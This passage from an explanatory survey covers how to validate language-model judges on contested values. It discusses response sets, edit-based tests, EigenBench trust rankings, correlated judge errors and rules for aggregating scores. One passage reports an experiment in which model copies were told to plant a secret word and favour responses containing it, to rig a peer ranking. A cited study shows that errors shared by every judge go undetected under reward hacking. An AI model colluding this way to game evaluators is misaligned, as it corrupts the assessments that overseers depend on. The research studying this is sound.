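Response sets also distinguish two situations that matter a great deal for contested principles. Suppose 100 people say whether Response C, which tells the user to report the friend today, respects the user's autonomy, and they split 50–50. Half of them may firmly think it does and half firmly think it doesn't, so half would object to any verdict from the judge. Or all 100 may accept either answer and have picked more or less at random, in which case nobody would object to either verdict.

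### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues used nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They ran the judges ten times on each item, with both kinds of instructions. They then chose the best judge by each measure of agreement and tested it on two practical jobs, deciding which outputs to suppress and estimating the share of outputs with some property. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice methods did as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

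That figure depends on simulated people. The datasets recorded only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a probability, $\beta$, that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, 57 people picked "not toxic" and 27 of them would also have accepted "toxic", so $\beta = 27/57 \approx 0.47$. The researchers estimated $\beta$ for the judge models, where it varied widely (from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries), and tried values across the same range for people. The 31% is therefore what a developer could lose if people would accept both options about as often as the models would.

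If people's $\beta$ is below about 0.2 to 0.3, one forced-choice measure does nearly as well as response sets. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the people's split of picks to the judge's, which shows how badly the judge's split would predict the people's. Reversing the direction of the divergence would have led the researchers to choose GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate the share of fluent summaries, adding 0.28 to the estimate's error on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened even with people's $\beta$ set to zero, because the judges could still count more than one rating as right.

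Their first recommendation is to fully specify the task, for example by adding a "maybe" or a "tie". Where that isn't possible, developers should ask raters to select every option they consider reasonable, although this takes more thought and may cost more. Developers who already have forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information. Developers who have only forced-choice ratings should use the divergence measure in the right direction.

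When raters had two options, a developer can correct existing data by adding $\beta$ times the share who didn't pick "toxic" to the share who did. In the example, this puts the share of people who accept "toxic" at $0.43 + 0.47 \times 0.57 \approx 0.70$. But the experiments held $\beta$ constant for all items in a task, and real comments differ. If 2% of people call a pancake recipe toxic, the same $\beta$ implies that 48% would accept that label. A developer would do better to estimate $\beta$ separately for clear and borderline items.

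### Whose response sets, and what threshold?

Anyone using response sets still has to choose which population of raters to use. Guerdan and colleagues assume that choice has been made, but a platform's trained moderators could have different response sets from the people such comments often target.

The developer also has to turn the response sets into a decision. If the platform removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it removes this one, because 70% accept that label. If it keeps comments that at least half could reasonably call not toxic, it keeps this one, because 60% accept that label too. The ratings give no reason to prefer either policy. The choice of policy and threshold also affects which judges look good. Under the first policy, Judge 2 makes the wrong decision with a threshold of 50%, but the right one with a threshold of 40% or 75%.

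Finally, the framework covers only tasks with a fixed set of options. Raters could tick 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale, but the method doesn't apply to continuous scores. It also assumes that everyone with the same response set for an item has the same chance of picking any given option. This may be false if, say, cautious and relaxed people resolve their doubts differently.

### Edits with a known effect

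A developer can test a judge without scoring responses by hand if it is clear how an edit should change the score. Response A ends by leaving the choice to the user. If the developer replaces that ending with an order to report the friend, the autonomy score should drop under any sensible reading of the principle, whether the original deserved a 9 or a 6.

The developer also needs edits that should change nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a pair of measures:

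$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \text{ for harmless edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \text{ for edits that matter}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the verdict on the original and $J(Tx)$ is the verdict on the edited version. A judge that gives every response a 7 has a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Either figure alone is therefore very weak evidence of a judge's quality, and most earlier tests of judges, such as those for length and formatting, measured only $S$.

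Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Harmless edits left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time, but edits that mattered changed it only 31.9% of the time. Judges were better at noticing when a claim became broader (from "in this basin" to "in all basins") than when it became more confident (from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves"). The difference in $R$ was 0.121, and it went the same way for all seven judges.

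The 31.9% probably includes some changes that happened by chance, since 5.5% of verdicts changed after harmless edits. But it may also leave out edits that some judges detected. The researchers asked for graded scores and applied their own cut-off to get the verdicts, so a judge that lowered its score without crossing the cut-off counted as missing the edit.

Human annotators decided which edits mattered, and the researchers required agreement of at least 0.75. A developer testing for kindness would need a similar rule, which would exclude the edits that people interpret differently. A judge that passes can recognize a loss of kindness where almost everyone would, but it may still judge the disputed cases eccentrically. As with the PoliticsBench controls, a correct order also doesn't show that the scores are centred in the right place.

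Even so, agreement with human labels can't supply this kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues also built simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers. These matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could agree with people fairly often without assessing an answer's content.

The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, automates both kinds of edit. It rewrites responses so that they clearly break the rubric, and it paraphrases them, lengthens them and changes their spacing. The researchers tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Llama model and two Claude models, and none was reliable on every benchmark. On transcripts of AI agents edited to contain a violation, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct verdict on 11 of 16 and the other three judges on 14 of 16. The judges had most trouble with student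 essays scored from 1 to 6, where Gemini gave the expected score to only four of ten paraphrased essays. These samples are so small that four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and the gap between 11 and 14 out of 16 could easily be chance. The results show that such tests are cheap to run, but they don't establish which judge is best.

### Repeating and rewording the question

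The easiest test is to give the judge the same question again and see whether its verdict changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts changed on repetition 13.6% of the time on average, and for 28% of the questions they changed so often that a stable answer would take 15 or more runs. A changed verdict doesn't show which of the two was wrong, although the paper describes the affected outcomes as incorrect. On a contested item, the judge might be switching between two reasonable answers, in which case both verdicts belong to the judge's response set.

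A judge may give the same verdict every time for a bad reason. Norman and colleagues found judges that were highly consistent from one run to the next but strongly biased by the order of the answers. Passing a repetition test shows only that a single run reflects the judge's usual verdict with that exact prompt.

Changing the wording of the judge's instructions is a more demanding test. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten judge models mark 600 pairs of questions and answers as accurate or not. More detailed instructions reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, though accuracy was rarely affected. With the detailed instructions, the judges made about as many mistakes as before, but more of them came from being too strict. A developer with an answer key can see that the two prompts are about equally good. A contested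 criterion has no answer key, so the developer would see only that far fewer responses passed and could not tell which pass rate was right.

It is also harder to reword a contested principle without changing its meaning. "Check the arithmetic" and "verify the sums" mean the same thing, but "be kind" and "be considerate" may not, because a blunt warning can be kind without being very considerate. If a judge's scores differ between the two, they may correctly reflect a difference in meaning. Developers should have people confirm that two wordings mean the same thing before counting a difference in scores as a failure.

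The remedy for an unreliable judge depends on the cause. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* distinguishes judges that are sensitive to wording from judges that rate quality differently than people do. More detailed instructions made the first kind more consistent, while changing the rating scale could bring the second kind closer to human ratings. Rewording the prompt can reveal sensitivity to wording without any human ratings, but it can't show whether a judge rates quality as people do.

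### Whether the overall score follows the rubric

Developers often ask a judge for a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. The verdict should be consistent with the scores. In the benefit-fraud example, Response D scores lower than Response A at every weighting of the two principles, so an overall verdict for D would contradict the judge's own scores.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turn this idea into a statistic called schematic adherence. They had four models compare answers to the 500 questions in Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. They fitted the equation

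$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$ and the $\beta$s are weights (unrelated to the $\beta$ above). Adherence is the share of the variation in overall scores that the criteria explain, with allowance for curves and interactions. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's figure was about 90%. All four are old or small models by now.

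Some of the variation that the title calls noise may come from judges following their instructions, which included considering how much each criterion should count in the question's domain. Suppose a judge cares only about correctness on half of the questions and only about style on the other half. If correctness and style are unrelated, a single set of weights will explain only half of the variation, even though the judge followed its instructions. The more closely the criteria rise and fall together, the smaller this effect becomes.

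Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between judges' scores on most pairs of criteria. They conclude that judges can't tell the criteria apart. They may be right, but better models may also write answers that are both more correct and more complete, in which case an accurate judge would produce high correlations too. A developer can distinguish these explanations by inserting a factual error into a well-written answer. If the style score falls as far as the correctness score, the judge is confusing style with correctness.

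A high adherence score shows that a judge's scores are consistent with one another, not that the criteria produced the verdict or that they are the right ones for kindness or fairness. The judges gave all six scores in one reply, so a judge could form an overall impression and then choose criterion scores to match. Its adherence would be almost perfect, even though the rubric had played no part in its verdict. When the researchers asked for the criteria one at a time, the scores changed a great deal, although the ranking of models stayed the same.

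Ranking the models can hide the problem. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in those scores. Feuer and colleagues say the conversion hides the uncertainty in the original verdicts. Part of the improvement is expected, because each Elo score pools a model's results on hundreds of questions, which cancels out much of the scatter.

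### Which responses are hard to judge

A judge could match people's scores fairly well on average and still struggle with responses that people find easy. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for this in SummEval, the collection of rated summaries. Eight people had rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and 17 small open models now did the same. For each group, the researchers fitted a model of the form

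$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = q_i - s_r - d_k - t_c$$

This gives the odds that a rater chooses a score of $c+1$ over $c$. They rise with the summary's quality ($q_i$) and fall with the rater's strictness ($s_r$), the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion ($d_k$) and the difficulty of that step up the scale ($t_c$). If the model predicts a 3.2 and the rater gives a 5, the residual is 1.8. The average size of the residuals for one summary on one criterion is its residual hardness.

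The correlation between people and judges was 0.37 on quality but only 0.145 on hardness. With just the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 on quality but was 0.09 on hardness. Judges had more trouble than people with consistency, which requires checking facts against the source, but less trouble with coherence, where 57% of summaries were hard for people and only 35% for judges.

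"Hardness" is a slightly misleading name, because the model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. Raters might all agree that a beautifully written but completely false summary deserves 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, but the model would predict something in between and record large residuals for both. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness can reflect structure missing from their model as well as disagreement. Averages over a few raters are also noisy, which lowers the correlation.

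A developer can calculate the judges' residuals without human ratings, then send the hardest responses to people. This could help catch unstable verdicts, but it would work less well for criteria like coherence, where responses that divide people may have low residual hardness. Low residual hardness shows that a panel's scores fit a simple pattern, and on a contested principle this could happen because the judges all interpret the principle the same way.

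### Screening judges before experts see them

Since no single test is enough, developers can run several in sequence. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. They had five judges score two versions of the coach, built on different base models, on seven measures. They first looked for scores that were missing, duplicated, constant or outside the scale. Next they compared three judges run locally with two commercial ones, tested whether judges favoured their own model family, and checked whether the choice between the two versions depended on the judge.

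The process caught some faults that didn't show in the raw scores, including coaching replies that had been cut off partway and one commercial judge's reports of hallucination, which no other judge supported. Two of the local judges passed the comparison on six of seven measures. No judge met the criterion for favouritism. It remained unclear which coach was better. One led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the difference didn't pass the researchers' test on any measure, and the cut-off replies may have lowered the other's scores.

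The rule for passing the comparison is lenient. A local judge passed on a measure if the researchers couldn't detect a difference between how well it agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. Differences are harder to detect with fewer test cases, so a judge is more likely to pass on 20 cases than on 200. DeShong and colleagues say that passing isn't evidence of equivalence. A developer could instead decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and require the data to rule out anything larger.

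A screening process should also be able to end without choosing a judge. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) tests judges of investment reasoning before anyone knows the returns. It classifies verdicts as publishable, qualified or invalid, and can withhold a ranking if the judge is too unstable. Once the returns are known, investors can check whether a judge that passed was any good, but no comparable result will be available for a judge of kindness.

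DeShong and colleagues propose a last stage, not yet carried out, in which experts grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. When a response gives advice on a contested question, the experts should mark every grade they consider reasonable. Otherwise the developer could reject a judge like Judge 1, which differs from the experts only in which grade it gives when more than one is reasonable.

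## Can agreement among judges replace ground truth?

Agreement among judge models can replace an answer key when the judges find correct answers more often than they make the same mistake, as is often the case on science questions. On a contested principle, agreement shows only what a particular group of models rates highly, and adding models to the group can reverse the ranking.

The best case for relying on agreement is EigenBench, a method from Cornell University for ranking models on traits such as kindness without any correct labels. It grew out of an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014), whose blog posts in *Archive for June, 2014* start from the way search engines rank web pages. A page is important if important pages link to it. Although this definition refers to itself, a computer can apply it by giving every page the same starting credit, passing the credit along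 the links, and repeating this until the totals settle. Aaronson proposed measuring morality in the same way, with people earning credit by cooperating with others who have a lot of it. In EigenBench, models earn credit when other models prefer their responses.

### From comparisons to scores

The researchers start with a group of models, a set of scenarios and a constitution. Their constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, one of which favours "actual caring rather than performative concern". Most of the scenarios are questions from the internet forum AskReddit. *EigenBench* then has these steps:

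1. Two models respond to a scenario. They don't see the constitution or know that anyone will judge them.
2. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each response, and picks the better one or declares a tie on each criterion. It doesn't know which models wrote the responses.
3. The judge repeats the comparison in the other order, and a reversed preference counts as a tie.
4. The researchers fit a statistical model to tens of thousands of these verdicts. It gives each judge a "judge lens" $u_i$, a list of numbers for how much the judge cares about various aspects of the constitution. It also gives each model a "disposition" $v_j$, a list of numbers for how its responses do on the same aspects.

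Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives $u_i \cdot v_j$, which measures how much judge $i$ likes model $j$'s responses. Leaving ties aside, the probability that judge $i$ prefers model $j$ to model $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_j}}{e^{u_i \cdot v_j} + e^{u_i \cdot v_k}}$$

Suppose there are two aspects, warmth and candour. One model's disposition is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0.5) prefers the warm model 62% of the time, and a judge with the lens (0.5, 1) prefers it 38% of the time. (In practice the aspects have no labels, and researchers have to guess what they represent.)

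The fitted values then produce a trust matrix $T$. Its entry $T_{ij}$ estimates how often judge $i$ would pick model $j$'s response as the best in the whole group, so each judge's row adds up to 1. The final scores satisfy

$$t = tT, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}$$

Each judge's opinion therefore counts in proportion to its own score. To find the scores, a computer starts with equal scores and repeatedly multiplies them by $T$ until they stop changing. If each judge passed the role of judge to the model whose response it rated best, $t_j$ would be the share of the time model $j$ spent as judge.

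The researchers convert these shares to Elo ratings, with 1500 for an average share. In a test of eight models on kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435. Those ratings correspond to shares of about 0.168 and 0.086, compared with 0.125 if all eight models had equal shares.

### What the checks show

EigenBench can detect a deliberate change in a model's character. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six models. After other researchers trained it on that constitution, it scored 1573.

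Assigned personas had a similar effect. The researchers gave five models five personas each, including "empathetic" and "corporate", and scored the 25 combinations for kindness. They attribute 79% of the variance in scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The 79% is all the variance that the model doesn't explain, so it includes any tendency for a persona to work better on one model than on another.

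Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, as a test of whether the wording affected the ratings. Each model's rating had a standard deviation of at most 16 points across the five versions, and models had no apparent advantage under the version they had written.

Changing the scenarios mattered more. The table shows five models' kindness ratings on the AskReddit questions and how many points each rating rose or fell on two other sets of scenarios, the moral dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas and volunteers' requests to the open-source chatbot Open Assistant.

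| Model | Rating on AskReddit | Change on AIRiskDilemmas | Change on Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | −24 | +1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | +8 | −70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1478 | −45 | −75 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | +25 | +91 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | +49 | +29 |

Grok 4 ranked fourth on the AskReddit questions and a close second on the Open Assistant requests, while GPT-4.1 fell from third to last. A kindness rating therefore means little without a description of the scenarios.

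The comparison with people is harder to interpret than it looks. Seven people, including some of the researchers, compared responses from the eight models on about 50 scenarios each. The researchers turned each person's choices into eight shares, like a row of the trust matrix, and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in their shares. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers concluded that models approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate one another's.

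The published formula for the first figure also pairs each person with themselves, at a distance of zero. Without those seven pairs, the average distance between two people is about 0.37, so the models were closer to people than people were to one another. But a judge with no preferences might also pass this test. It would give each of the eight models a share of 0.125, which puts it in the middle of people who disagree in different directions, and a judge in the middle is usually closer to each person than the people are to one another. The seven people's judge lenses pointed in such different directions that their average was close to zero, which is the lens of a judge with no preferences. EigenBench's kindness scores are only about 0.19 away from eight equal shares, much less than the typical distance between a person and a model.

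### Recovering a science ranking

One check uses GPQA, 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged which of two models' answers was right, without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the correct order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.77. A random ranking would do this well about once in 200,000 tries.

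Most of this success came from comparisons involving the weaker models. The method placed all nine of the best models above all six of the worst, and ordered the bottom six with one mistake. Among the top nine, it got 25 of 36 pairs right, where guessing would get 18 on average.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose model $i$ answers correctly with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer with probability $c$. Models $i$ and $j$ then agree with probability

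$$p_i p_j + c(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

If model $i$ becomes more accurate, its agreement with model $j$ rises as long as $p_j$, the accuracy of model $j$, is greater than $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the probability that two wrong answers match. With four options and random mistakes, $c$ is 1/3, so any judge that is right more than 25% of the time tends to agree more with more accurate models. Models can share many mistakes without distorting the ranking, provided they are right often enough. If wrong answers match 60% of the time, the threshold is still only 37.5%, and 14 of the 15 models were above that on GPQA.

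A good ranking of models doesn't mean that the consensus on each question is reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from older OpenAI models on GPQA and a set of competition mathematics problems. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check, GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. A ranking can still be accurate despite these errors because it averages over hundreds of questions, but a developer who uses a panel to label individual responses for training doesn't benefit from that averaging.

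### From science questions to values

EigenBench argues that its GPQA result supports using the method where no ground truth exists. The result does show that the arithmetic works and that models' judgements of one another reflect more than self-preference. But the ranking came out right because competent models converge on the correct answers to science questions, even when different companies trained them on different data. This convergence makes agreement on GPQA evidence of truth.

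When values are contested, judges may agree for reasons other than being correct. Suppose seven of eight judges rate Response C, which tells the user to report the friend today, as failing to respect the user's autonomy. They may have detected a problem that any careful reader would notice. Or they may have learned from similar text and similar human ratings that a chatbot should lay out options instead of giving orders. In that second case, "correct" in the formula above could be replaced by "conventional among chatbots", and the method would rank the models by how conventional they are, but the verdicts would look the same as in the first.

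Models also differ in how they read a constitution. When Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures who judged one another's kindness, their judge lenses ranged from secular figures such as Richard Feynman and Lenin at one end to Pope Francis at the other. In a run with 37 models and no personas, the statistical model's predictions of new verdicts kept improving until the lenses had about 30 dimensions. The judges evidently differed in many ways, and the final score reduces those differences to a single number.

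### Shared mistakes

When questions have an answer key, researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

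Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, marking other models' answers right if they matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them, and it underrated stronger models. If this carries over to values, a panel would mark down a model that understood kindness better than the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel provides. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth

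$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$ votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar limit when they pooled judges of Indian-language answers.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where the labels are fixed. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though people had an advantage because their own majority set the correct labels.

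Choosing judges from different companies helps less than developers might hope. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, with Claude and Gemini the most similar. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can have little effect. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

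$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations for pairs of models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26), using simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity. In their measurements, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

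Gorbett and colleagues also devised a partial check that needs no answer key. They give two judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The check could establish without labels that at least 11% were false. However, it misses any error that the judges make consistently. For example, it would catch two judges that both call Response A kinder than B and B kinder than A, but not two judges with the same steady bias towards A.

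On contested criteria, developers can't calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth, because the formula depends on the judges' errors, and only an answer key can show which verdicts are errors. They could use a figure from factual tasks, but models might share values more or less than they share factual mistakes.

### When labels aren't necessary

Theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which judges' scores reveal the true ranking without labels. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that the number of score levels makes a large difference to whether this is possible.

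Start with a judge that only passes or fails each response. It passes a share $h$ of good responses and a smaller share $f$ of bad ones. If a share $\pi$ of a model's responses are good, its pass rate is

$$f + (h-f)\pi$$

A model that gives good responses more often therefore has a higher pass rate, even if the judge is poor and nobody knows $h$ or $f$. With $h = 0.7$ and $f = 0.4$, models whose responses are good 80% and 60% of the time have pass rates of 64% and 58%, which are inaccurate but rank the models correctly.

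With three or more levels, the ranking can be impossible to recover, even from unlimited data. Suppose a judge gives two models the following scores for kindness.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Model Y | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 |

If the judge is accurate, Model Y is kinder. But perhaps the judge gives a 3 to pleasant but mediocre responses, and a 2 to the kindest ones because they contain some unwelcome advice. In that case, swapping the top two levels gives true averages of 2.4 for Model X and 2.0 for Model Y, so Model X is kinder. In both cases the judge gives the lowest score only to the worst responses, which satisfies Vossler and colleagues' condition on how judges order responses, and we can't tell from the scores which case is true.

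The result for two levels also depends on the judge treating every model alike, except perhaps itself. A judge that passes 70% of good responses from most models, but 90% from models that share its outlook, breaks this condition and can rank models in the wrong order. Vossler and colleagues note that judges tend to be more consistent when the task is objective, and their theorems assume that each response has a true score, which is what people dispute about a contested criterion. They recommend stating assumptions as prior probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes under different priors.

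*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) takes a more optimistic approach. It assumes that all judges share one scale of quality and differ only in how sharply they distinguish good responses from bad. If we ignore ties and question length, judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma_k(s_i - s_j))$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' qualities and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sharpness. The qualities and sharpnesses can be recovered, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But $\gamma_k$ has to be positive, so if one judge consistently ranked models in the opposite order from the rest, for example because it had a minority view of kindness, the best fit would give it a sharpness near zero, as if it were guessing.

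None of these methods can find a mistake that all the judges make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the problem with the balanced response in PoliticsBench is general. If each score is the response's quality plus the judge's error, raising the quality and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding the shared error therefore requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

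*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proposes a paired design to separate quality from a bias towards superficial features such as length. Without this design or correct labels, the analyst's assumptions determine how much of a score counts as bias. When a value is disputed, as with political bias, people don't agree on which pair to compare.

### Do better-aligned models judge better?

EigenBench gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, on the premise that models better at following a constitution are also better at judging whether others follow it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably depends on the trait. They expect kind models to be good judges of kindness, but see less reason to expect plainspoken models to be good judges of plain speaking.

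*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) offers some support for the premise. The researchers ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and again by how well they judged other models' answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, which consists mainly of technical requests, and 0.84 on the more open-ended AlpacaEval. However, both rankings used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, so a model with similar preferences to GPT-4o's would do well in both. The researchers also discarded the comparisons in which GPT-4o's verdict depended on the order of the answers, which was more than half of them on each benchmark. Without this step, the correlation was much lower.

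They have better evidence from human votes. Combining their test of judging ability with a separate test of following instructions produced a ranking of 23 models that correlated at 0.94 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Good judges seem to write answers that people like. General ability would explain this, since a stronger model is usually better at both jobs, but ability doesn't settle whether kindness requires candour. A judge that treats candour as part of kindness will write candid responses, and if most of the panel scores warmth higher, that judge will get a low score and lose influence over what counts as kind.

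In the published results, the weighting had a limited effect, and the choice of models can matter more. For kindness, the highest-scoring judge had about twice the weight of the lowest, and on GPQA the ratio was only 1.6.

### Who is in the group

Suppose models A1 and A2 share one outlook and model B has another. Each judge gives models with its own outlook, including itself, twice the weight of the others. The trust matrix is

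$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4&0.2\\0.4&0.4&0.2\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

All three models start with equal scores of 0.333. B's score falls to 0.300, then to 0.290, and settles at 0.286, while A1 and A2 end up with 0.357 each. If two more models with B's outlook are added, and no existing response or preference changes, the three B models score 0.211 each, ahead of A1 and A2 at 0.184 each.

The scores in this example are little more than a count of the models that share each outlook. Each score is proportional to twice the number of models that share the outlook plus the number that don't, so A leads 5 to 4 at first and B leads 8 to 7 afterwards.

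Something similar may have happened in the researchers' own tests. In a group of four models, Grok 4 was rated kinder than GPT-4.1, 1501 to 1482. After the researchers added two Claude models, GPT-4.1 was ahead, 1487 to 1478. The researchers consider the ratings relatively stable, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried to rig the ranking. They told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include a secret word in their responses and to prefer any response containing it, then added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The copies' ratings rose rapidly as more were added, but the ordinary personas kept roughly the same ratings relative to one another. The copies didn't always obey, and the researchers expect that more forceful instructions would let the copies dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

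A defender of EigenBench can reply that a poll's results also change when the pollster asks different people, and that this doesn't make polls meaningless. Once the models, constitution and scenarios are fixed, the scores are well defined, because the equation $t = tT$ has exactly one solution that adds up to 1. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of that solution. Other researchers can check a claim such as "These eight models, judging one another on AskReddit questions, put Gemini 2.5 Pro first for kindness." Such a claim is also useful to a developer who wants to know whether training has changed a model's character.

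The reply is right, but a group of models is less natural than a polled population such as Canada's adults, because somebody has to decide whether four versions of Claude Sonnet count as one judge or four. The researchers' largest group had 37 models, including six from OpenAI and one from Baidu, so a company that releases more models gets more votes. A poll of a chatbot's users also matters to its developer because the chatbot's answers affect those users. The developer would need some other reason to care about the preferences of 37 models, such as evidence that they match the users' preferences.

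*EigenBench* can also include human judges and give them a fixed share of the weight, however many models are in the group. In a trial with two people and six models, the ratings based on models alone generally fell between the two people's ratings. Somebody still has to decide how much weight each person gets, which is part of the larger problem of combining the values of people who disagree.

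## Can one number stand for people who disagree?

A single number can stand for people who disagree only if some rule combines their scores, and reasonable rules can favour opposite responses. This would be true even if the judge model predicted every user's score exactly.

### Averages, majorities and medians

Suppose such a judge reports how users rate two of the replies about the friend's benefit fraud. Response A sets out the options, and Response B advises talking to the friend first. Sixty percent of users give A a 6 and B a 5. The other 40% find A evasive, so they give it a 1 and B a 9.

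| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.0 | 6.6 | B |
| Share of users who prefer it | 60% | 40% | A |
| Median score | 6 | 5 | A |
| Score from the less satisfied group | 1 | 5 | B |

The average favours B because the minority prefers it by eight points, while the majority prefers the alternative by only one. That is a good reason to choose B if a point means the same to everyone. But the majority may avoid the ends of the scale, so their one-point gap may reflect a strong preference. If each of their points is worth $k$ of the minority's, B's lead is $0.4 \times 8 - 0.6 \times k$, which is negative when $k$ is above about 5.3. We can't determine $k$ from the scores alone.

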